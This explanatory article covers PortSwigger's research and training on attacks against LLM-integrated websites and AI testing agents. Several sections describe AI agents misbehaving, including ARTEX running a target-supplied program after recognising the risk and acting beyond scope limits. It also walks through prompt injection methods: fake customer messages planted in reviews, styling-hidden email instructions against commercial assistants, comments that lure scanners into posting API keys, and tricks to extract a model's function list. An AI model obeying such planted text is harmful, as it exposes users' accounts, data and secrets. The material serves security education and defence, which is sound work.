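# PortSwigger Research and its work on web LLM attacks and prompt injection

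## PortSwigger, its researchers and the basic ideas

PortSwigger is a British company that makes software for testing website security. Its main product, Burp Suite, sits between a tester's browser and a website so the tester can read, alter and resend the messages that pass between them. Since about the start of 2024, the company has also taught people how to attack, and therefore defend, websites that contain a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and produces text. Much of that teaching concerns prompt injection, which is text that an attacker writes to make a model act against the intentions of its developer or user.

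PortSwigger is primarily a software vendor. In a press release from Knutsford, in north-west England, it calls itself an application security software provider (PortSwigger, 2025). By November 2026 its products included a free Community Edition of Burp Suite, a Professional edition, an automated scanner for large organisations, and Burp AT, which uses AI agents to assist human testers. Its research and training support that business, but they also reach many people who never buy its products.

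### Three outlets

PortSwigger publishes through a research blog, a training site and a company blog. All three share one web domain, so it is easy to credit the research team with something from the training site. The November 2026 version of PortSwigger's *Upcoming Conference Talks* links to them separately as Research, Academy and Blog.

The company's researchers use its research blog to describe new ways of attacking websites. The longer articles usually accompany talks at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences held in Las Vegas each August.

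The training site, the Web Security Academy, is free and covers about thirty topics, from decades-old database attacks to attacks on language models. Each topic has a written explanation, and many have labs, which are deliberately vulnerable practice websites that students solve by completing a specified attack. According to PortSwigger's *Who is behind the Web Security Academy?*, the company's founder, Dafydd Stuttard, created the core content instead of publishing a third edition of *The Web Application Hacker's Handbook*, which he had written with Marcus Pinto. A small team now maintains the Academy.

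The company blog mostly covers products. PortSwigger's *Two months of Burp AI*, a typical post, promotes features such as using AI to discard false alarms about broken access control, a flaw that lets users reach data or functions they should not. The blog also advertises the researchers' work. In *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, Hughes (2026) introduced a project whose full write-up was on the research blog.

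PortSwigger often turns material from its research blog into Academy lessons. When the Academy added lessons on web cache deception, an attack that tricks a site into storing one user's private page where others can fetch it, PortSwigger credited a paper its research team had presented at Black Hat in 2024. The lessons on language models are not based on a comparable paper.

### The research team

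In November 2026 the research section listed five people. James Kettle is Director of Research. PortSwigger's page *James Kettle* lists his recent subjects as HTTP desync attacks and the automated search for unknown classes of vulnerability. HTTP is the protocol browsers and web servers use to exchange requests and responses. A desync attack exploits a disagreement between two of a site's servers about where one request ends and the next begins, so that part of an attacker's request is treated as part of somebody else's.

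Gareth Heyes works on what happens inside the browser. Black Hat's *Gareth Heyes* (2024) describes him as a specialist in cross-site scripting (an attack that runs the attacker's script in another user's browser) with a long-standing interest in using CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, in ways nobody planned. Zakhar Fedotkin analyses source code, and PortSwigger's *Zakhar Fedotkin* mentions his work on flaws in image-processing libraries and HTTP client software. Tom Stacey, like Kettle, studies HTTP. According to PortSwigger's *Tom Stacey*, he is best known for his work on neglected forms of desync attack. The fifth member, Alex Craig, does not yet appear as a speaker in the team's list of talks.

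The researchers specialise in browsers, protocols and parsers (the parts of a program that work out the structure of incoming text), not language models. Their usual method is to find two components that parse the same input differently, which also matters in Heyes's attacks on AI systems.

### How the attacks work

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes useful to a website, and to an attacker, once a developer connects it to the application's data, functions and users. That connection is an LLM integration. The functions the model can call are LLM APIs, which other writers refer to as tools, functions or plugins.

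Suppose a customer types "Where is my order?" into a shop's chat window. The exchange behind the window goes roughly like this:

1. The shop's software sends the question to the model, with a description of the functions available to it.
2. The model replies with a request to call the order-lookup function and the arguments for it, in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read.
3. The shop's software runs the function and adds the result to the conversation.
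4. The software calls the model again, and the model writes the customer a sentence about the parcel.

Some integrations need a further round, where the software first calls a separate function to build a valid request for an outside service. In either case, the model doesn't access the order database itself. Ordinary code does that at the model's request, and it can reject the request. The customer sees only the final reply and may not know that any function ran. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, the main page of the Academy's course, therefore advises asking the user for confirmation before the model calls an outside API.

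In **direct prompt injection**, the attacker talks to the model. Suppose the shop has told its assistant to discuss only deliveries. A visitor types that this rule no longer applies and asks for the address on another customer's order. If the model complies and the lookup function does not check who is asking, the visitor gets the address. The model receives the developer's rules and the visitor's message together as text. Training can make it favour the rules, but the format does not guarantee that it will.

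**Indirect prompt injection** hides the attacker's text in something the model will read later, such as a web page, a review or an email. PortSwigger illustrates it with a user called Carlos, who asks an assistant to summarise his latest email. The assistant calls a function to fetch the message. The message contains a friendly greeting, then a request to forward all of Carlos's mail to someone called Peter. The assistant treats this as an instruction and calls a second function, which creates the forwarding rule.

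Carlos did nothing unusual, and the attacker never had access to his assistant. This makes indirect injection the more serious form for most applications. An attacker who injects text indirectly acts with the victim's permissions, while one who injects it directly is normally limited to what the site allows in their own session (unless the site doesn't check, as in the shop). PortSwigger therefore treats the problem as closely tied to permissions. It says a well-built integration can get a model to ignore instructions inside an email, though attackers have ways of getting round that too.

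The course draws its comparisons from two older web attacks. The first is **server-side request forgery** (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to systems that the attacker cannot reach directly. For example, a site might let users set a profile picture by entering the address of an image, and the server fetches whatever is at that address. An attacker could enter the address of an administration page that only machines inside the company's network can open. The server is inside the network, so it can fetch the page. PortSwigger compares attacks on LLM integrations to this at a high level. The attacker uses the model, which they can reach, to get at internal functions that they cannot reach directly.

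The comparison is useful mostly because it helps a tester decide where to look. A tester who finds an SSRF flaw goes on to check what else the server can reach. Similarly, the functions a chatbot can call matter much more than a rude or off-topic reply.

**Cross-site scripting** (XSS), by contrast, targets a site's users. In the classic version, an attacker posts a comment containing JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run. If the site displays the comment without neutralising the code, every visitor's browser runs it as though the site had written it, and the script can then act as that visitor on the site. An attacker can achieve the same result through a language model. When a user asks a site's assistant to describe a web page, hidden text on that page can induce the model to include a script in its answer. If the site displays the answer unchanged, the user's browser runs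 the script. The site's mistake is called insecure output handling, which means passing a model's output to another system, here a browser, without checking or cleaning it.

This last example works only if a prompt injection causes the model to write the script and the page then displays the model's output without encoding it. If the output were encoded, the script would appear as harmless text in the chat window. Even developers who can't reliably prevent prompt injection can therefore stop the script from running, using the same output encoding that web developers have used against XSS for years.

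### Where the prompt injection work sits

Most of PortSwigger's work on prompt injection is in the Academy. The research blog published little about it until recently. The version of PortSwigger's *Research Articles* that runs from November 2022 to April 2025 lists no titles about prompt injection or any other attack on language models. The articles cover subjects such as web caches, race conditions, email parsers and cookies.

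AI first appears on that list in early 2025, as a tool for the tester. Shadow Repeater, from 20 February 2025, is subtitled "AI-enhanced manual testing". It is named after Repeater, the part of Burp Suite where a tester edits a request by hand and sends it again. According to TrustFoundry, a security firm that reviewed Burp's early AI features, Heyes wrote Shadow Repeater to improve the testing of parameters, the individual pieces of input in a request, for common flaws such as XSS. Document My Pentest followed on 23 April 2025. It is designed to have AI write up the tester's work during a pentest, or penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break into a system. With both tools, the human does the hacking and the target is an ordinary website.

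Judging by the titles, the later record looks much the same. Risk Discovery's *blogs research*, an aggregator's copy of several security feeds, has ten later PortSwigger articles, ending with the team's yearly list of the top web hacking techniques for 2025. None of them mentions prompt injection in its title, and neither does any talk listed in PortSwigger's *Talks*, which goes up to August 2026. Heyes spoke in July 2025 on "offensive AI plugin development", which again means building AI tools for testers. The largest AI project, the HTTP Terminator, is also a testing tool. Kettle (2026), in *Can AI do novel security research?*, built it to invent new desync attacks and try them on live websites.

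*CSS*, a paper Heyes presented at Black Hat in August 2026, is mainly about webmail. It shows how an email's styling can escape the filters of services such as Outlook and Fastmail, and even be used to steal passwords. Although its title doesn't suggest it, the paper also contains two original demonstrations of indirect prompt injection against commercial AI products.

The first was against Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in model. Heyes wrote an email, opened in Fastmail, that showed its reader a sentence in French. The model received different text, which the email's styling hid from human readers. This text contained instructions to follow when the user asked for a translation. When the user asked, Atlas opened a series of tabs whose addresses spelled out the user's name to an outside server. Heyes worded the instructions so that Atlas would not ask for permission.

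For the second, Heyes and a colleague, Pete Hendy, targeted Cowork, an AI assistant from Anthropic that can read a user's Gmail and draft replies. They disguised their email as a coworker's request for help with a hacking competition. The user told Cowork to go through the inbox and respond to messages. Cowork found a token for Slack, the workplace chat service, in another email and copied it into a draft. When the user opened the draft, a gap in Gmail's filtering caused the browser to send the token to an outside server.

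Requiring a person to approve every outgoing email would not have stopped this attack, because viewing the draft was enough to leak the token. The Atlas attack also got past a confirmation step. Confirmation is still worth having, but both attacks went through a part of the process that the person could not judge.

Heyes gives no success rates for either attack, so the demonstrations show that such attacks were possible but not how often they would work. He recommends that webmail developers isolate each message from the rest of the page, filter styling more strictly and restrict image requests. He offers no defences for the makers of AI assistants. Even so, within days Paganini (2026) highlighted the AI risk in the headline *Webmail CSS Attacks Expose a New Risk for AI-Powered Email Tools*.

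The Academy's course is about two and a half years older than that paper. The earliest mention of it appears to be in issue 215 of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, *Cloud Threat Landscape, Web LLM Security Labs, Azure Logs Primer*, which recommended the written material and hands-on labs. The issue is undated, but it reports as news the public release of Nightshade, a tool that lets artists spoil their images for AI training. Nightshade was released in January 2024, so the course was online by about the end of that month. It may have launched somewhat earlier, but this evidence does not establish a 2023 launch.

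SecureFlag, another security-training company, offered this kind of practice before PortSwigger did. It announced its prompt injection labs on 29 November 2023.

It is unclear who wrote PortSwigger's course. Black Hat's *James Kettle* credits Kettle with designing many of the Academy's topics and labs but does not mention this course, and the Academy's credits do not link anyone to it.

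## What the Web LLM attacks course teaches

The course builds on a comparison between LLM attacks and server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which the attacker works through a system that the site already trusts. Unlike an SSRF attacker, who has to supply a web address, someone attacking through a chat window can type the request in ordinary English.

PortSwigger lists three goals an attacker might have: getting data the model can access, triggering harmful actions through its functions, and attacking other users of the same model. The SSRF comparison fits the first two well but the third less well, because the third targets another user rather than a hidden system.

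### The test method

PortSwigger recommends that testers find the model's inputs, work out what data and APIs it can reach, and then probe those for weaknesses.

The direct input is usually the chat message. Indirect inputs include web pages, emails, the results of function calls and the model's training data. A tester needs to know who can write to each of these. For example, if the model reads reviews during a conversation, any registered customer who can post a review can put text into that conversation.

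The easiest way to find the functions is to ask the model. This often works because the application has to describe its functions to the model before the model can use them. If the model declines, PortSwigger suggests giving it false context, such as a claim to be its developer, and asking again. The answer may be wrong, so it is worth checking with a harmless call, as students do in two of the labs.

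The tester then sends classic web attacks through every function on the list. PortSwigger's example is path traversal. If a function takes a file name, an attacker can supply one that points outside the intended folder and opens another file on the server.

### A chat that can run database commands

PortSwigger's lab on excessive agency is a website with a support chat, where the student has to delete a user called Carlos. The student asks the model which APIs it can use, and its reply includes a debugging function that runs complete SQL statements on the database. The student then asks the model to read the users table, which contains usernames and passwords, and to delete Carlos from it. The attack requires only direct requests in the attacker's own chat messages.

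PortSwigger uses "excessive agency" to describe a model that has access to sensitive functions and can be persuaded to use them unsafely. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks security risks, also applies the term to damage caused by the model's own mistakes, without an attacker. OWASP traces the problem to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. This lab has all three: the function accepts any SQL statement, the database account behind it can delete users, and nobody has to approve the deletion.

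The simplest fix is to remove the debugging function from the chat. OWASP warns about tools that developers try out and then leave connected. If an assistant needs the database to recommend products, OWASP would let it read the products table and nothing else. Read-only access to the whole database would have saved Carlos's account but still exposed his password.

Since PortSwigger wrote the course, OWASP has moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in its August 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that expert opinion and the record of real incidents agreed most clearly on this risk.

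### A flaw behind a harmless function

The model in PortSwigger's lab on vulnerabilities in LLM APIs has a more ordinary set of functions: password reset, newsletter subscription and product information. The student has to delete a file from the server, which probably requires running commands on its operating system, though none of the functions openly provides a way to do that.

PortSwigger suggests testing the newsletter function first. Functions that send email sometimes do it by running an operating-system command. The password reset also sends email, but it would be tricky to test because the student has no account on the site.

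The student first asks the model to subscribe a normal address. A confirmation email arrives, which shows that the student can use the function through the chat. The student then replaces the part of the address before the @ sign with a harmless command that prints the name of the account the server is running under. Punctuation around the command makes the server's shell, the program that runs typed commands, execute it. The confirmation email arrives at an address beginning with "carlos", so the server must have run the command and put the result into the address. The student completes the lab with a command that deletes the file.

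This is command injection, a vulnerability that long predates chatbots. The newsletter function apparently inserts the address into a command and passes it to the shell, which cannot distinguish the developer's text from the customer's. The fix belongs in that function, which should reject addresses containing shell commands and, preferably, send mail without using a shell. The remedy for the SQL chat, removing the model's access to the function, is less attractive here because a site may reasonably want its assistant to handle newsletter sign-ups.

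*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, OWASP's entry on insecure output handling, covers this kind of flaw because the dangerous text reaches the shell as output from the model. OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate whatever it sends to a function.

The lab also shows why a tester shouldn't trust the chat's replies. After the last call, the model's reply may indicate that something went wrong, even though the server has deleted the file.

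### Instructions in a product review

In PortSwigger's lab on indirect prompt injection, a user named Carlos often asks the site's chat about a leather jacket. The model behind the chat can delete accounts and change email addresses, and it uses product reviews to answer questions. The attacker has an ordinary account and can post reviews from it.

The delete function has some protection, as the model returns an error if a student who isn't logged in asks it to delete an account. Once logged in, the student can ask the model to change their email address, and it does so without requesting more information. This suggests that the functions act on whichever account is logged in. To delete Carlos's account, the attacker needs the call to come from Carlos's own conversation.

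The student then tests the idea on another product, an umbrella. A review says the umbrella is out of stock and names the administrator as its author. When the student asks about the umbrella, the model repeats the claim, which shows that text in a review can influence its answers.

The attack review begins with praise for the product. It then uses brackets and a line to imitate the end of the review, and adds a fake message from the customer. The message thanks the assistant for the information and asks it to delete the account. The student tests the review on their own account, which is deleted, and then posts the same review on the leather jacket's page. When Carlos asks about the jacket, the model calls the delete function from his session.

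The attack passes every permission check because Carlos is logged in and allowed to delete his own account, but the application never checks that he wants to. OWASP recommends that a person approve any high-impact action, and that developers build the approval into the function or the system behind it. Having the model ask "Are you sure?" in the chat would be much weaker, because the attacker could include a fake "yes" in the review. The site could instead require Carlos to confirm on a page that the model cannot operate. It could also remove the assistant's power to delete accounts, which the assistant does not need to answer questions about jackets.

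### A chat reply that runs as code

The lab on insecure output handling has the same victim and the same jacket, but the attack doesn't use any delete function in the model. PortSwigger built the site to encode reviews on the product page, so any HTML, the markup language of web pages, appears there as plain text. The chat window displays the model's replies without encoding them, so it shows reviews unsafely.

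The student checks this with a piece of HTML that makes a pop-up appear. The pop-up appears when the student types the HTML into the chat, but not on the product page when the student posts it as a review. When the student then asks the chat about that product, the browser runs the code and the pop-up appears again, even though the model's reply includes a warning about potentially harmful code in a review.

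For the real attack, the student writes a short piece of HTML that loads the reader's account page inside the chat page and submits its delete-account form. The browser allows this because both pages are on the same site and the reader is logged in.

A review containing only this code fails. The model returns an error and the student's test account is not deleted, which PortSwigger takes as a sign that the model detected the code and ignored it. The student then puts the code into a sentence about a free T-shirt that supposedly had it printed on the front. The model includes the code in its answer, and the browser deletes the account. Posting the same review under the leather jacket leads to the deletion of Carlos's account.

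The T-shirt review doesn't tell the model to do anything, although PortSwigger calls it an injected prompt. The model only reports what a customer wrote, as intended, so the attack is closer to ordinary XSS than to the fake customer message in the previous lab.

The chat window lacks output encoding. OWASP also recommends a content security policy, a set of rules for which scripts a page may run. Neither would have prevented the attack with the fake customer message, because no script ran in Carlos's browser.

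### Solutions that may not work

All four labs use a live model, and PortSwigger says it cannot guarantee that its published solutions will work every time. Students may have to reword a prompt or try a slightly different approach.

Some users have had inconsistent results in the labs. Romeo (2024) reported on PortSwigger's forum, in *Exploiting insecure output handling in LLMs not solving*, that the suggested solution deleted their own profile, but that Carlos never seemed to ask about the jacket. A member of staff tried the solution the next day and solved the lab. A student blogger, yashfren, had to send the final newsletter command several times in *Walkthrough* and never found out why. In the output-handling lab, the same student found that the model caught the pop-up code once but let it through on another attempt.

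These are only anecdotes, and PortSwigger gives no success rates, but they suggest that a single refusal is weak evidence that a site is safe. An attacker can usually try again, and each customer question about the product is another chance for a planted review to work.

### The email example

PortSwigger's email example works much like the attack with the fake customer message. Carlos asks his assistant only to summarize an email. When the application passes the email's text to the model, the conversation contains a request from Carlos and another from the sender. The model follows the sender's request and creates a rule that forwards Carlos's emails to Peter. The rule continues to forward later emails after Carlos closes the assistant.

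OWASP describes a nearly identical case, in which an email tricks a mail summariser into forwarding sensitive information. The developer could give the assistant a tool that only reads mail, so it has no forwarding function to call. The developer could also give the assistant read-only permission on the mail service, so the service rejects any attempt to change something.

OWASP's other suggestion is to make the user review each outgoing message and press "send". That is less secure, since Heyes's attack on Cowork leaked a token as soon as the user opened a draft. OWASP adds that limiting how fast the assistant can send mail would reduce the damage, but this would do little in PortSwigger's example, where the attacker needs only one function call to create a lasting rule.

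PortSwigger says that a correctly integrated model can "understand" (its quotation marks) that it should ignore instructions inside a web page or email, but it doesn't explain what correct integration involves. It adds that an attacker might get round this protection by making the instruction look like an important system message, or by adding a fake reply from the user, as in the jacket review. The claim is reasonable if it means that good integration makes these attacks harder, but it isn't a guarantee that the model will ignore them.

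The wording is also at least as old as 18 January 2024, when a Chinese security site reposted it, and PortSwigger had not changed it by September 2025. Models have improved a great deal since it was written, but their makers still plan for injections that succeed. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the network requests that an attacker could use to steal data. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, quotes OpenAI as saying that injected text could still affect how the model behaves.

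Researchers at Aim Labs had already got past the classifiers in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, which are programs that try to recognise injected instructions. Their attack made Copilot place private data in the address of a link, so that a click would send the data to the attacker. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" in any system that combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Carlos's email assistant has all three. OWASP's 2026 advice, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

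### Training data

PortSwigger covers training data leaks briefly and has no lab on them. A model may have memorised some of its training text, and an attacker can try to extract it by supplying the words that came before it, such as the start of an error message or a known username, and asking the model to complete the sentence. A model can produce a plausible continuation without having memorised anything, so testers need to compare a supposed leak with a real record.

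PortSwigger says that sensitive data can end up in the training set if the model doesn't filter its output properly, which is slightly confused. Output filtering may stop a leak from reaching a user, but it doesn't change what the model has already learned (unless the developer later trains a model on that output). PortSwigger's other explanation is more convincing: users sometimes type in sensitive information, and developers fail to remove all of it from the stored data.

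PortSwigger also classifies training data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, as a type of indirect prompt injection. OWASP (2023) listed poisoning and prompt injection as separate risks, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* shows that they remain separate in the 2026 list. PortSwigger's classification has some logic, because in both poisoning and indirect prompt injection, untrusted text reaches the model without the attacker having to talk to it. OWASP's categories also overlap somewhat, since *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* mentions prompt injection in two of its example scenarios.

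Still, OWASP's division is more useful to someone fixing the problem. A malicious review affects the model when the model reads it, and the site can delete the review, whereas poisoned training data changes the model itself. Poisoned data can also create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is hard to find by testing because it appears only in response to a particular trigger.

The defences also differ. OWASP recommends defending against poisoning by tracking where data came from, vetting suppliers and watching for anomalies during training. A site that uses another company's model can do little of this, but it can still restrict the model's functions to limit the damage from either attack.

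### The recommended defences

PortSwigger advises developers to treat every API that the model can call as publicly accessible, because anyone who can talk to the model can, in effect, try to call its functions. Each function therefore needs the protections of a public API, starting with a check that the caller has logged in.

The application should also enforce permissions itself rather than rely on the model to do so. Ordinary code can apply the same rule to every request, however persuasive the attacker's message is. OWASP adds that a function should act with the permissions of the user it is serving. If every request reaches the database through one powerful shared account, the database cannot distinguish Carlos's requests from an attacker's. PortSwigger repeats the advice about enforcing permissions in its later lesson on AI agents that test websites, *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*,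 but says only that good permission controls reduce indirect prompt injection "to some extent". A permission check would not have stopped the deletion of Carlos's account, because he had permission to delete it.

PortSwigger's rule for data is to give the model only what its lowest-privileged user may see, because the model might reveal anything it takes in. This matters especially for fine-tuning, which is extra training on a developer's own data, because the application can't check afterwards who is entitled to each piece of information before the model uses it. But if developers applied the rule to all data, they could not build an assistant that reads a user's private email. When the application fetches information during a conversation, it makes more sense to give the model only what the person asking is allowed to see.

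PortSwigger warns developers not to rely on prompts to block attacks, because an attacker can tell the model to ignore an instruction not to use certain APIs. Such instructions may make misuse less likely, but the application still needs its own checks.

This advice doesn't fully cover PortSwigger's own labs. The section on defences omits encoding the model's output, which would have stopped the T-shirt attack. PortSwigger does recommend asking the user for confirmation before a function call, but only in passing, when explaining how LLM APIs work. A developer who followed all the advice in the defences section but read nothing else could still leave Carlos vulnerable to both of the attacks that used product reviews.

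## AI agents that test websites, as targets and as tools

An AI-powered scanner is a security tool in which a model browses a website and decides what to test. An attacker who plants text in a product review has to wait for a customer to ask about that product, but a scanner is easier to reach because it is designed to read every page it can find. The Academy has a newer set of lessons on attacking these scanners. PortSwigger also builds its own AI testing agents, which its researchers have had trouble controlling even without an attacker.

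### Scanners that read hostile pages

Older scanners log in to a site, follow its links, send test requests and compare the responses with known signs of a vulnerability. They do not interpret what a page is for. PortSwigger describes AI-powered scanners as using a model to read each response, work out what the application is doing, and choose the next tool and request. This helps them find mistakes in a site's business logic, such as a shop that accepts an order for a negative number of jackets. Because the model reads the site's text, anyone who can post there can try to influence the scanner's next step.

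Scanners are worth hijacking because companies often run them inside the internal network, with a user's login and access to services that outsiders can't reach. PortSwigger compares the attack to cross-site request forgery (CSRF), which also uses someone else's privileges. In CSRF, a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request that the visitor didn't intend.

Mayoral-Vilches, Rynning and Pornillos (2025) used a malicious web server to hijack a security tool called Cybersecurity AI. They preferred to compare the attack to XSS, because the tool treated text that should have been data as instructions. XSS better explains how the attack gets in, while CSRF better explains why it does so much damage. However, the usual CSRF defence, a secret token in the site's forms, doesn't work here. A malicious page on another site can't read the token, but a hijacked scanner is already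 on the site, so it can read the token and submit it like any other user.

PortSwigger doesn't give a release date for these lessons, which have at least two labs. In one, *Exploiting AI agents to exfiltrate sensitive information*, the site gives each user an API key, a secret that lets software act on the user's behalf. The scanner has Carlos's login so that it can test pages that require logging in. The student has an ordinary account and can comment on blog posts.

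The student posts a comment that looks like a security flaw report, claiming that the site fails to hide API keys in comments and that posting a real key would confirm this. When the student starts a scan, the scanner reads the comment, fetches Carlos's key and publishes it in a new comment, where the student can copy it. Blocking the scanner's connections to outside servers would not have prevented this, because the scanner posted the key through the site's own comment form.

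This comment is harder to deal with than a malicious product review. A shopping assistant never needs to follow instructions in a review, but a scanner needs to follow up signs of a flaw, many of which it finds in the page's text. PortSwigger says that a bare order to delete a user is less likely to work than a request that seems to come from a researcher or administrator, or that warns of data loss. It also advises testers to spread their attempts across different pages, since conflicting instructions on one page can confuse the model.

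PortSwigger's *Exploiting AI agents to trigger secondary vulnerabilities* adds an older web flaw called routing-based SSRF. Many sites have a front-end server that uses each request's Host header, which names the site the browser wants, to decide where to send the request. If the front end accepts any value, a request that names an internal address may reach a machine outsiders are not supposed to use. The student has to plant text that makes the scanner exploit such a flaw from inside the network and delete Carlos's account.

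PortSwigger put this lab online before publishing a solution, but the lesson explains the general sequence. The attacker injects text instructing the scanner to request an administration page with an altered Host header. To see the response, the attacker can also have the scanner post it as a comment. The attack depends on mistakes by both the front end and the model, so a developer could stop it by making the front end reject hostnames it doesn't serve.

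Both labs use a live model and collect telemetry, including logs of AI interactions. PortSwigger explains in a separate privacy notice what it does with the data. Students should assume that the company can read the prompts they write.

PortSwigger's advice on defence assumes that an attacker may succeed in influencing the model. It tells companies to:

- give the scanner only the permissions that the current test needs;
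- use dedicated test accounts, separate from those of real administrators;
- enforce access rules in the application or API;
- treat any text that users can change as a possible injection.

A dedicated account would largely prevent the harm shown in the API key lab, because the stolen key wouldn't belong to a real user. It would help less in the SSRF lab, where the attack relies mainly on the scanner's position on the network. PortSwigger says the scanner's environment should be constrained, but its four principles don't cover how to limit what the scanner can reach.

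### ARTEX and its targets

In late November 2026, two security teams showed that a website could attack ARTEX, an AI testing agent that criminals were using. ARTEX is an open-source agent that appeared in July 2026 and plans and carries out penetration tests with little human help. By November, the FBI was warning that criminals had used it since at least August. In South Korea, attackers used it to steal records on some 67,000 people from financial companies, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked by Its Own Targets* (2026).

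NebuSec, an AI security company, built seven decoy services containing things an attacker would want. David (2026) reports in *ARTEX Honeypots* that the first six got NebuSec's code to run inside ARTEX in 33 of 36 lab runs, using two models. The seventh, which NebuSec designed after seeing those results, worked in all eight runs.

None of the seven relied on giving the model instructions. One exposed a code repository, which ARTEX copied with a standard tool, and a flaw in that tool let a malicious settings file run code. Three hid code in files that ARTEX routinely opened, such as backups in a Python format that can run code when loaded. The other three offered working credentials that the agent could get only by running a program the target supplied. NebuSec says the agent recognised the risk in these cases and ran the program anyway.

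NebuSec also planted eight ordinary prompt injections. ARTEX downloaded seven of them and obeyed none.

*ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes a different route. Joensen, who works for the Danish consultancy Baldur Security, put what looked like a developer's leaked key on the company's home page, with a note about a script that would decrypt it. ARTEX found the script, considered whether it was a trap and refused to run it. Joensen then changed the server to return misleading error messages, so running the script looked like normal troubleshooting. After several harmless replies, the model ran it, which gave Joensen a command line inside ARTEX.

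Joensen's attack therefore used prompt injection, but NebuSec's successful attacks did not. Joensen uses the term himself, and it fits because text written by an attacker made the model act against its user's intentions, even though the text wasn't phrased as an order.

The two results are compatible. Models have become fairly good at refusing blunt commands from a web page, but they can still be persuaded, and refusing commands doesn't protect them from a dangerous file that looks routine. Neither test measures how often such traps would work against real criminals, because NebuSec chose its own decoys and Joensen documented a single successful run with one model.

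The damage was serious because ARTEX ran everything in one container, a package that separates software from the rest of a machine, and kept the operator's model API key, database password and login-signing key there too. Neither team broke out of the container, but code running inside it could already reach those secrets. David recommends giving each task a disposable sandbox with no secrets and limited network access. This advice protects whoever runs the scanner, whereas PortSwigger's four principles mostly protect the site being tested.

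Joensen also got ARTEX to attack itself. He created an internet address under his company's domain that pointed back to whatever machine looked it up, and ARTEX started building tools to scan it. In an authorised test, an outdated address could similarly lead an agent to another company's systems. A third team, Café Security Research, read ARTEX's code and found that it applied its scope limits to its own records but not to the commands its agents ran.

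### The HTTP Terminator

Kettle had to deal with straying agents as well, in a project with a very different aim. He built the HTTP Terminator to find out whether AI could invent new attack techniques, as opposed to finding more examples of known ones. He chose desync attacks, which make a site's servers confuse one visitor's request with another's, because he had spent four years studying them and could tell whether an idea was new. The system follows his own way of working, in four stages:

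1. **Ideation:** a model generates possible techniques.
2. **Evaluation:** software tries them on live websites whose owners allow security testing.
3. **Weaponization:** agents try to turn a working technique into proof of real harm on a particular site.
4. **Cascade:** each discovery becomes a source of ideas for more.

Before building the first stage, Kettle tested whether models could reinvent a technique that he had devised but never published. The technique detects whether a front-end server alters text before passing it on. Servers usually reject headers that are too long, and on one site the limit was 64,040 characters. When Kettle included one particular two-byte sequence, there was room for only 64,030 other characters, so the front end must have expanded the two bytes to ten.

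The best OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time never suggested this when he asked a general question about detecting such changes. The success rate rose to 5% when he asked about one specific kind of text and ruled out an easy answer. He then gave the models a hint by describing an older technique of his that used a length limit for another purpose, and the rate fell back to 0%. The older technique also involved timing, and the models' answers focused on that instead of the length limit.

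Kettle repeated the test shortly before publishing in August 2026, and GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 30% of the time with the same hint. This is a large improvement, but he tested only one technique and doesn't say how often the newer model succeeded without the hint.

The drop to 0% shaped the rest of the design. When Kettle asked for new desync techniques, the model mostly repeated published ones, including his own. He therefore gave it fragments of one to three sentences as inspiration. The system split 138 technical specifications for web and email protocols into 15,000 of these fragments. The model proposed up to five techniques per fragment, and 30,000 remained after the system removed duplicates. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026) highlights the finding that more context can make a model less creative, and rates Kettle's method above the HTTP flaws it uncovered.

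The system tested these candidate attacks on 30,000 websites, sending each domain less than one request per second. In each test, it sends an ordinary request that always gets the same response. It then sends a candidate attack over a separate connection and checks whether the response to the ordinary request changes. If it does, one visitor's traffic may be affecting another's. The test doesn't depend on what the new response looks like, so it can detect kinds of desync that nobody has described.

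About 700 targets were vulnerable. The most productive technique exposed more than 200 sites, including an American bank's. It came from a sentence about a content type (a label for a message's format) meant for responses. Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to that sentence because it had nothing to do with requests.

The third stage was meant to make a site mix up its responses, so that the attacker received one intended for another visitor. This was often unreliable, because the front end might detect an extra response and close the connection. An agent proposed sixteen improvements, and the system tested them all. The only one that worked was to leave the hidden request one byte short, so that the server waited for the next visitor's request before answering. This removed the timing problem completely on the sites where it applied.

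These were real attacks on working systems, though the owners had authorised testing. Kettle designed his system to stop as soon as it had proof, to limit the effect on users. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) reports that his system still accidentally stole a live API key from a bank.

### What the researcher added

Kettle found that his own judgement mattered most in the cascade. A bug in his software once garbled a request, and this made an investment site leak part of its memory. He realised that the system was provoking many kinds of dangerous behaviour but ignoring everything except desyncs, so he added a check for other strange responses. After he adjusted it, the check flagged a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server, which its developers have since fixed.

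He also tried to automate this stage by asking a model to explain each finding and look for wider implications. The model made small connections well but struggled to make the larger ones that he could see. The new desync techniques it suggested led only to minor findings, perhaps because most of the good ideas had already come from the specifications.

The exception was **Shared-Parser Confusion**, which Kettle considers one of the project's most important discoveries. The model's analysis of the content type that had exposed so many sites included the idea that a server might use the same code to read requests and responses, and so apply rules meant for responses to an incoming request. Sometimes the analysis also included the conclusion that an attacker could reach any response-processing feature this way. Kettle recognised how far the idea extended, checked it against earlier research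 and validated it. The closest published work, by the researcher Orange Tsai, concerned only Apache's web server.

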